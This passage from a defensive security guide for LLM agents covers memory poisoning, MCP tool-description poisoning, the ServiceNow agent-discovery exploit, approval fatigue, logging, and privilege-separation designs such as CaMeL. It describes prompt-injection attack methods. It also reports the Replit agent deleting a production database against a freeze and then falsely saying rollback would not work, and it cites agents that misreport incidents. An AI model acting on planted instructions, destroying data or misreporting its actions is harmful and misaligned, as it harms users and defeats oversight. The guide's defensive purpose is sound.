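| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
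| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

With all the stages combined, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3–66% of cases, depending on the model. For notes about opinions and preferences, the range was 41–74%. When the later request was unrelated to the note, the attack worked at most 5% of the time.

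Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the others because it rarely saved the action notes, but it still acted on most of those already in memory. It also saved 64.2% of the notes about opinions and preferences. A memory store therefore isn't trustworthy just because the current model rarely saves dangerous notes, especially if another model or an older version wrote some of the notes.

The application around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every preference note when the researchers arranged documents and memory tools as OpenAI does, but fewer when they used arrangements modeled on Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers then tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases. The attacks therefore work outside the laboratory, but the rate would probably be lower for attacks that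 hadn't already succeeded once.

Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. Both ran the same model, so the differences come from how the agents handle memory. Planted text entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Of the notes that entered memory, 17% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes both entered memory and influenced a later session.

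Hermes saves notes more readily than OpenClaw and loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its notes only when the model calls a search tool. The difference in how often they saved notes was largest for false facts that contained no instructions, such as a made-up company policy. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and Hermes saved 65%. The experiment used only one model, so the exact rates may differ for others.

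In both studies, guardrails worked better against some attacks than others. An automatically refined system prompt reduced the rate at which Kimi saved preference notes to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the attack had adapted to the prompt. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best found 84% of attacks with recognizable instructions or patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

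Companies already try to plant such notes for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic and found 50 prompts from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's own assistant with one of these prompts already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and does not report how many notes the assistants saved.

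These buttons would get past a rule that only the user may save notes, because the prompt arrives mislabeled as the user's own message.

### Repairing a memory store

The most important repair is to label each note with its source. Application code should attach the label when it saves the note, based on the least trusted text in the context window at that moment. Dash and colleagues warn that models can't reliably tell which source a statement came from, so the code shouldn't rely on the model for the label. If the application later loads the courier note with the label "web page", it can treat the conversation as if it contained that page and withhold the booking tool.

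The drawback is that if an assistant reads web pages in most conversations, it will label most notes as untrusted, even those the user dictated. The developer can avoid this by using a separate model call to write the notes from the user's messages alone. The application must then also mark prompts that a link has filled in, so that they don't count as the user's words.

Developers can also restrict what a note may contain. The shop's assistant could store only a language, a unit of weight and a courier from the companies the shop already uses. A planted article might still change the courier, but it couldn't add a new company or an address for sending files. Developers have to enforce these limits in code rather than in the system prompt.

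An expiry date limits how long a planted note can do harm, and makes most sense for notes the user never confirmed. It doesn't prevent harm before that date, and a note in Hermes can take effect in the next conversation.

Most assistants let users view and delete their notes, according to Microsoft. Few people are likely to look, and a preference for a courier wouldn't stand out. The assistant could instead show users each note and its source when saving it. When a user deletes a note, the application should also remove any summaries or procedures that the model derived from it.

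There is little evidence for these repairs. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) stated in July that nobody had measured how much defenses against poisoning through tools would reduce usefulness. The two experiments above tested prompts and detectors but not origin labels or expiry dates, so the argument for those two is based on how they work.

### Tool descriptions as model input

An attacker can reach the memory store through a tool's output as well as through a web page. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows an agent through a series of sessions, assumes an attacker who controls only what a tool returns. Many agents now use tools that outside suppliers write and run.

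Applications often connect to third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and which was involved in the GitHub leak. A supplier publishes a program called an MCP server. When an application connects to it, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each. The application puts the descriptions in the context window, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call.

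A tool description is therefore model input, like a web page, and it reaches the model before anyone calls the tool. If the shop connects a parcel-tracking server, the model receives the supplier's description even when a customer asks only about a refund, and that text could influence how the model uses the refund tool. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for hidden instructions in a tool description. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners adds that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier can gain an advantage without hiding instructions.

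A tool can also change after approval. Suppose someone at the shop reads the tracking tool's description in May and approves it. In June a thief takes over the supplier's account and rewrites the description. The application fetches the new text the next time it connects and uses it under the old approval. Researchers call it a rug pull when a supplier gains trust with a harmless tool and later makes it malicious. If the server runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change what the tool does without changing its description.

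### A census of public MCP servers

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. A scanner checked the source code of 14,353 of them for known patterns of weakness. Kraishan also compared the published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

| Finding | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their listed description, packages or address | 4,547 of 8,900 | 51.1% |
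| Made such a change without changing any identifier | About 3,600 of 8,900 | 40.6% |
| Moved to a different host under the same name | 370 of 8,900 | 4.2% |
| Flagged for a high-severity weakness | 1,599 of 14,353 | 11.1% |
| Flagged for tool poisoning | 0 of 14,353 | 0% |

Many of these changes are probably harmless. The 40.6% includes every server that reworded its entry in the registry, even to correct a spelling mistake, and Kraishan believes most of the 370 moves were routine. But an application can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Approvals also go out of date quickly. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

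The registry does not record tool definitions, which include the descriptions that models read. Nobody can tell from its data whether a supplier has rewritten a definition, so the true rate of change may be higher.

The scanner also raised many false alarms. Kraishan checked a sample of its results by hand and estimated that about 7.6% of the scanned servers really had a high-severity weakness. Most of these servers were exposed to the network without proper authentication. One person did all the checking, so this estimate is approximate.

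Other studies have found some tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a survey that reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found six suspicious descriptions in another registry, four of which were demonstrations. Differences between the scanners may explain much of the variation in these results. Kraishan's scanner looked for known patterns, so it would miss disguised wording, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. Kraishan's count of zero is good evidence that obvious poisoning is rare in the public registry, but it reveals little about carefully hidden instructions.

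Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers running on the internet in July 2026. Of the 414 audited, 91.8% had no OAuth login, though some may be meant for public use. Of the 640 working servers Padilla had first confirmed, 41.6% disappeared within three days, so a company that connects to such a server may have little idea who will be running it next month.

### Pinning versions and reviewing descriptions

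Version pinning means an application accepts only the exact version of a tool that someone reviewed. For a tool that runs on the shop's own computers, the application can record the package's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. For a remote server, it can record the address and a fingerprint of the tool list, check both at every connection, and disable any tool that has changed until someone reviews it.

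Schneider recommends pinning descriptions at approval. Kraishan wants the registry to keep a version history of tool definitions and to require new consent when a server moves to a new host. The joint guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions that the organization checks regularly.

Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including a description that was malicious from the start. It also doesn't detect when a remote supplier changes the code behind an unchanged description. The shop should therefore send the tracking server only a parcel number, which limits the loss if the server misuses it. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews them, so a reviewer needs to have time for this.

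A tool description should explain what the tool does and what inputs it needs. A reviewer should question any text about other tools, unrelated files or things to keep from the user. Schneider gives an example that presents such text as an audit requirement, so official language doesn't show that a description is safe. A project's popularity is not evidence of safety either, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in it.

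The shop could also write its own plain tool descriptions and have the application show the model those instead of the supplier's. This would fit the joint guidance's advice to standardize descriptions and avoid persuasive language. The text of the tool's replies would still come from the supplier.

### How a weak agent gets a strong one to act

A company may divide work among several agents so that the one talking to strangers has few permissions. This division gives little protection if that agent can ask a more powerful one to act. Schneider describes a customer-service system in which a triage agent reads customers' messages and a transaction agent can change accounts and move money. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The triage agent passes it on as part of the case, and the transaction agent carries it out because the request came from another agent. A supervising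 agent then logs the change as legitimate, since every agent followed the procedure.

The joint guidance recommends that agents prove their identity to one another and sign their commands. These measures stop an outsider from posing as the triage agent or altering its messages on the way, but they can't show that the customer wrote the sentence asking for a refund.

The message therefore needs a second label, attached by application code, that records the least trusted text the sender has read. The refund code can then refuse any request that a customer could have caused, unless that customer is entitled to the refund.

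### ServiceNow's agent discovery

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another. AppOmni, a security firm, showed in 2025 how someone with few rights could exploit this. Aaron Costello, who did the research, set up a test user who could create tickets but not read other people's:

1. The user wrote instructions in the description of a new ticket.
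2. An administrator started an agent that reads and categorizes tickets.
3. That agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent, which can read and change records.
4. The second agent copied text from a ticket that the user couldn't open into the user's own ticket.

The agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the access controls didn't stop the copying. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an attacker an administrator and to email data out. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, gives no success rates. The AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

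The attack was possible because, by default, the available models supported agent discovery, the software put agents from the same channel into one team, and newly published agents were discoverable. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello agreed that there was no bug, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

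That makes it a clear design flaw. Customers can change the settings, but ServiceNow's defaults connect agents that nobody has decided to connect, and AppOmni found that administrators often don't realize it. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow did issue patches for an ordinary vulnerability in the same product.

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, so that the agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. It also recommends that a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. ServiceNow lets customers restrict who may discover or invoke an agent, but this wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

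### Structural risks in the joint guidance

The joint guidance of May 2026 uses the term "structural risks" for dangers that come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In its example, planning, retrieval and execution agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the extra messages and tool calls overload the system, before any attack occurs. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious outside tool. The tool sends instructions back, takes over another agent, and uses the agents' trust in one another to spread false information and reach private documents.

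A reviewer who looked only for injected text would miss the first half of this failure. The guidance recommends separate roles, such as one agent that reads and another that acts, with strict controls wherever one hands work to the other. It also recommends that permission to delegate expire and that there be a record of who granted it. Limits on how long tasks can run and how many resources they can use would help with the overload. Hossain and colleagues likewise conclude that weak isolation lets a flaw in one part of an agent spread to others.

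The guidance also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This adds little protection if the agents run the same model and read the same text.

### Two agents with the same permissions

Suppose one developer builds two agents for the shop, and both are allowed to order stock. The price agent reads competitors' websites, while the stock agent reads only the shop's own inventory. A trust boundary between them may seem unnecessary, because they have the same developer and the same permissions, and an attacker who controls the price agent can already place orders through it.

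But a message from the price agent may bring text written by a competitor into a context window that previously held only the shop's data. Even though the agents have identical permissions, there is a trust boundary between them because they read data from different sources.

Checking messages at that boundary would achieve little while the price agent can place orders itself. The developer should first remove that agent's ordering tool, which it doesn't need to compare prices. An attacker would then have to go through the stock agent, so checking the messages would be useful. The price agent could send only a product number and a price, and code could reject prices outside a normal range. A false price within that range could still lead to a bad order.

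Even if the price agent has to keep its ordering tool, checking its messages is worthwhile because it keeps planted text out of the stock agent's memory. The shop can then shut down the price agent after an attack and keep using the stock agent.

Messages from the stock agent to the price agent need a different check. The stock agent hasn't read any text from strangers, but its messages may contain sales figures, which the price agent could reveal in the address of the next page it opens.

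## Human approval, limits and records

A false price from the shop's price agent can pass every check in code and still lead to a bad order. The shop could have a person approve large orders before the application places them. Whether that helps depends on what the person sees and how often they have to approve an order.

### What an approval step has to do

Brauchler's Black Hat slides include an approval that fails because nothing ties the question the user sees to the function the application runs. The user says yes to "Approve friend request?", and the application then runs a function that transfers money.

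Human approval works as a control only if application code writes the approval request from the call it is about to run. For a refund at the shop, the code could show the amount, the order number and the card that will receive the money. It could also show that the request came by email from someone who isn't the customer on the order. NCC Group also wants the user to confirm through something that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a button. A typed "yes" in the chat is weaker because the model then interprets what the user agreed to.

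An approval should cover only the call the person reviewed. The application saves the call and its parameters while it waits for approval, then runs the saved copy. If the model later produces a call with a different amount, the application has to request approval again. Some systems also let the person correct a parameter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives Amazon's Bedrock Agents as an example. After a correction, the application should run the corrected call and record both versions.

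An accurate approval request doesn't help much if the person can't tell whether the action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a software project. The command looks ordinary, but a malicious package in the project makes it read the user's login key. The application can show the effect of some actions before the person approves them, such as which records a deletion would remove. When it can't, approval adds little protection, and a sandbox has to contain the harm.

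The person also needs time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to check the agent's choices and foresee the consequences while pursuing their own goal. The shop could instead send refund requests to an employee whose job is to check them.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, text that steers the model could also influence whether a person is asked to approve the action.

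### Whether people read the prompts

A common objection is that people stop reading prompts that appear often, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, which a careful user would also approve. The figure also comes from one coding agent, so it is weak evidence about a shopper who confirms one purchase a month. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny, but they may have preferred another approach.

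Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Testers' refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with a hypothesis that review weakens as requests accumulate, proposed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers. But refusals were already low early in the session, so fatigue within a session can't fully explain why testers refused so rarely. The evidence is also limited because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little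 to lose, and because Anthropic was defending its decision to make auto mode the default.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests may read them all, but after approving 300 harmless actions, they will probably approve the next. Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which lets actions run without individual approval.

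Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group got an approval prompt for every action. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, and got an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

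The group with rules blocked a share of the overreach that was 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The study shows that people can approve unwanted actions even when they aren't flooded with requests. It doesn't refute the objection, because eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue and the two designs differed in other ways.

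### Approving every write or only the costly ones

NCC Group recommends that most applications ask for confirmation before any write operation. This suits an assistant that occasionally buys something, because its user will remember what they wanted. It is less practical for a coding agent, which may change hundreds of files in an afternoon.

The joint guidance instead has organizations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person then approves those where a mistake would be expensive, such as system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. At the shop, the rules might be:

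| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Proceed |
| Refund up to $50 to a logged-in customer whose order qualifies | Proceed after checks in code, up to a daily total |
| Refund a larger amount | An employee approves |
| Delete logs or change the payment account | Never through the assistant |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about eight times in 1,000 actions.

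Human approval fails when designers classify a harmful action as safe, because nobody then reviews it. Sending data outside the company is the easiest action to misjudge. It can seem safe because it changes nothing in the company's own systems, but the company can't take the data back.

A classifier can review actions between the two extremes. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Those figures measure convenience and don't show how many attacks the classifier misses. In an earlier test of 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorized, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

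Requiring human approval for every write makes sense when an agent rarely writes. For an agent that writes often, it is better to require approval only for irreversible or costly actions, provided that code limits everything else.

### Reversibility and the Replit deletion

An action is reversible if the owner can restore the earlier state without relying on the agent, before serious harm results. This requires a backup that the agent can't delete and an owner who knows how to use it.

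In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. SaaStr says he repeated the instruction eleven times in capitals, but the platform had no way to enforce it. Development and production shared one database, so the agent could reach live data while working on unfinished code.

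The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, so the deletion was technically reversible. SaaStr says the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. The deletion only narrowly met the definition of reversible above, because Lemkin relied on the agent to learn whether he could undo it.

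The agent also generated an explanation that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, since its claim about the rollback was false.

Replit has since separated the databases. Its agent can no longer modify the production database directly and reads live data from a read-only copy. When the owner publishes a new version, the platform flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and applies the changes only after the owner approves. Approval works much better here because it is rarely needed and the owner can see the likely effect. An owner who removes a production database has seven days to ask for it back.

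Unlike Lemkin, many users can't recover what they lost. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files and found that the damage was unrecoverable in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share of all such mistakes that are unrecoverable is probably lower.

A file system built by researchers holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system had the same success rate as the usual set-up and needed fewer user interactions. The user reviews the changes once at the end instead of answering many prompts, but rejecting them can't undo the leak of a password.

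### Limits on spending, calls and loops

Actions too small to need approval can add up. An application has a design flaw if nothing outside the model limits how much an agent spends, how often it calls tools or how long it loops. The joint guidance warns of sponge attacks, which use up computing power, memory or calls to outside services. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search can use up the same resources without an attacker.

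The cost of a loop grows faster than the number of steps, because the application sends the whole context window again at every step. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the shop's assistant uses this model and starts with 10,000 tokens of context. At each step, the model writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 800, which adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The total input for *n* steps is 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

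| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | 2,000 | $0.62 |
| 15 | 255,000 | 3,000 | $1.08 |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | 20,000 | $24.20 |

Ten times as many steps cost 39 times as much. If 1,000 emails each start a loop of 100 steps, the shop pays $24,200. A limit of 15 steps would reduce the bill to $1,080, and a daily budget could stop the loops sooner. Any discount for repeated input would lower these figures.

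The refund tool needs its own limit on the total refunded each day. If all customers share one limit, a single person could use it up and stop everyone else's refunds, so the shop also needs a limit for each customer. When the assistant reaches a limit, it should stop and pass the case to an employee. Similarly, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

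### What records must hold

After an incident, investigators have to work out whose text led to which action. In the joint guidance's example of an accountability risk, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Each agent makes part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which agent caused the error. The guidance recommends a unified log of everything that agents send one another.

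For each action, the records should hold the following, linked by a common identifier:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All text in the context window | What did the model read before producing the call? |
| The origin of each part | Who wrote it, and how did it get there? |
| The tool call, its parameters and the result | What did the application do? |
| The identity used | Which agent acted, for whom, and with which account? |
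| The approval | Who approved the action, when, and what did the screen show? |
| Model version and settings | Can a tester reproduce the behavior? |

If a stranger's email causes a wrongful refund, investigators can use these records to trace the payment back to the email. Without the recorded origins, they would see only that the shop's assistant made a refund. The approval record should also show how many requests the person had already answered that day, since an approval after 300 requests is weak evidence that the person considered it carefully.

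Application code has to write these records, because an agent's own account may be false. Zhong and colleagues found that, in cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and made false claims about what had happened another 11% of the time. The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. It also warns that tools may act where the system can't monitor them, so the shop should keep its payment provider's records too.

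The guidance acknowledges that full logs are large and repetitive. The 100-step loop above sends almost six million tokens, but all except about 110,000 repeat earlier text. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards saves most of the space without losing any information.

Privacy is harder to protect because full prompts contain customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes passwords. The guidance lists prompts among the data that make agent systems attractive to attackers. The shop can remove credentials before saving a prompt, let only a few investigators read the full text, and delete that text sooner than the records of tool calls and approvals.

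Early deletion can also destroy evidence. The planted note about a courier took effect three weeks after the manager's assistant read the article. If the shop deleted prompts after two weeks, investigators would find the note and the booking but not the article's text. Keeping only a hash of the text would let them check whether a suspected article was the one the assistant read, but not recover the text of an unknown one. The application could instead keep the source text of each saved note as long as the note exists, and delete other prompts on the normal schedule.

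## Designs that keep untrusted content away from authority

Approval prompts, spending limits and logs deal with a dangerous tool call after a model has produced it. A developer can also split the application so that untrusted text goes only to models without sensitive tools.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They also require the agent's output to be harmless to whatever receives it next, such as another agent or a browser that loads images.

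The two sides don't need different models. An application can call one model twice, with different tools and a different context window each time.

### NCC Group's three designs

Brauchler describes three ways to build this separation. He says all three have reduced risk in real deployments, but gives no measurements. NCC Group's website dates his article January 2020, but it was online by March 2025.

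The gatekeeper is probably the easiest to build. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant what reviewers think of a kettle:

1. The user-facing model, which can also manage the customer's account, produces a call to a summary function.
2. Ordinary code passes the reviews to a data-facing model that has no sensitive tools.
3. The code shows the resulting summary to the customer.
4. In the user-facing model's context window, the code puts a placeholder where the summary would have been.

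A malicious review can then cause a false summary but not a purchase. The placeholder has to stay in place for the rest of the conversation, because a summary of untrusted text is itself untrusted. The user-facing model is a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets text into its context window by any other route can use all of the model's tools.

An orchestration tree handles each task in a separate model call, known as a leaf. A root model reads the user's request and a list of recently used leaves, then chooses a leaf. The leaf has only the tools and data for its task, and its output never reaches the root. If choosing a leaf requires extra data, a branch between the root and the leaves can read it. Information moves only down the tree, so malicious content in a branch can affect that branch's leaves but not the rest of the tree.

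The library could have one leaf for renewing loans and another for summarizing book reviews. The root has the same weakness as the gatekeeper's user-facing model. Developers may also want to pass results between leaves, for instance when a visitor asks the library to reserve the best-reviewed atlas. For every such exception, they have to check who could have written the data, and Brauchler warns that this may become a lasting maintenance burden.

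In a state machine, the application is in one state at a time, and each state offers only a few tools. An IT support agent might start in general conversation and enter a password-reset state when an employee asks for one. Brauchler gives three ways to stop untrusted text from exploiting these changes:

- Only the user's own words can change the state.
- Retrieved text can change the state, but a sensitive state starts without any earlier output and does nothing until the user gives further input.
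- Each state works as an orchestration tree of its own.

State machines suit products with fixed procedures. Large state machines are hard to debug, and users can't see the current state, so they may ask for something it doesn't allow.

### The same designs under other names

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, some of which match Brauchler's designs:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Brauchler's nearest design |
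|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results, though a user's prompt can select the wrong action | The root of an orchestration tree |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of those calls | A state machine that only the user's words can move |
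| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result | Falsify the result for its own document | A gatekeeper with one reader per document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text | Falsify the value that the quarantined model returns | Gatekeeper |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles | None |
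| Context-minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Distort the answer if it is in the retrieved results | None |

Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern is essentially the same design as the gatekeeper. In Willison's version, the privileged model can also pass a placeholder to a tool, and ordinary software fills in the real text when the tool runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call that software the orchestrator, while Brauchler uses the word for a model. A reviewer who finds an "orchestrator" on a diagram should ask whether it is a model, since prompt injection can steer a model but not ordinary code.

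A plan-then-execute agent chooses its actions before it reads untrusted content, but that content can still affect how the actions are carried out. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan contains one calendar lookup and one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. The risk also depends on the tools in the plan. If a plan only searches for files and moves them, planted text could still make the agent find confidential files and put them on a public drive.

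### CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in his dual-LLM design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without having read the attacker's text.

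The researchers' answer was CaMeL, which they published in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a record of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fixes which tools can run and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When a step needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
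3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. The policy might allow email to a known address but require the user's approval for one taken from the notes.

The privileged model's provider never receives the contents of the notes. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model running on the user's own computer might be enough, which would keep the notes private.

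CaMeL's protection depends on policies that someone has to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this. Policies that are too strict also bring back approval fatigue.

The tags can also miss information that a program reveals through which branch it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives roughly this example. A program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the mark as secret only if the program carries out the removal. For a rich customer, the program skips that step, so the mark stays public and the program can email it to an outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise concludes that tags that track data, but not how it affects which branch runs, are not enough for every plan.

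Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the code that retries failed programs, which sits outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. They built a successor, RANDORI, in a language whose tracking they proved correct with a proof-checking program. The proof does not rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish. Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection.

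A team of agents can still be hijacked when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of GPT-5.2 agents to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent handled the summary safely as data, but included it in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider.

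Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the problem of lost labels between agents with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data in separate fields. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, so a reviewer has to check that every branch is acceptable.

### What may cross between the two sides

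A privileged model often needs some information from untrusted content. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) limits this information to whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, and excludes free text.

In an example from Brauchler's slides, a user wants a raincoat. A model without sensitive tools reads the reviews and recommends coat 33, and the privileged model receives only that product identifier. Ordinary code should check that coat 33 exists, because a model that validates its own output could pass off an instruction as an identifier.

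Email addresses are harder to handle because an attacker's address is as well formed as Bob's. Checking the format doesn't help, so the application should accept only addresses it already has on record. Length limits give partial protection at best. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a coding agent that receives outside code only as a list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive such formatting but don't rule it out.

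A value can also be valid but wrong. Suppose a model reads a product description and suggests how many to buy. A dishonest seller could raise the suggestion from 5 to 500, which is still a whole number. Code can reject anything above 10, and the buyer can confirm the order, but a suggestion of 9 would probably pass both checks. The model's choice of product can be wrong in the same way, since coat 33 might be the attacker's own.

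A useful test is whether the attacker could have done the same thing without an injection. If a model only decides whether each file is an invoice, an injection in a malicious file can cause the file to be sent to the accounts department. A convincing fake invoice would be sent there too, so the design gives the attacker little new power. The seller's false quantity fails this test because the seller couldn't otherwise fill in the buyer's order.

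Information that the privileged side sends to the quarantined model also needs care, since type-directed separation doesn't limit it. Brauchler allows it to include sensitive user data only if the quarantined model has no write operations. Even then, the model's text may end up in an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide private data in characters the user can't see. It is safest to give the model only the private data its task requires.

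### What separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL. AssetOpsBench contains industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo is their own version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro represents older models here.

| Benchmark and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
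| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| AssetOpsBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
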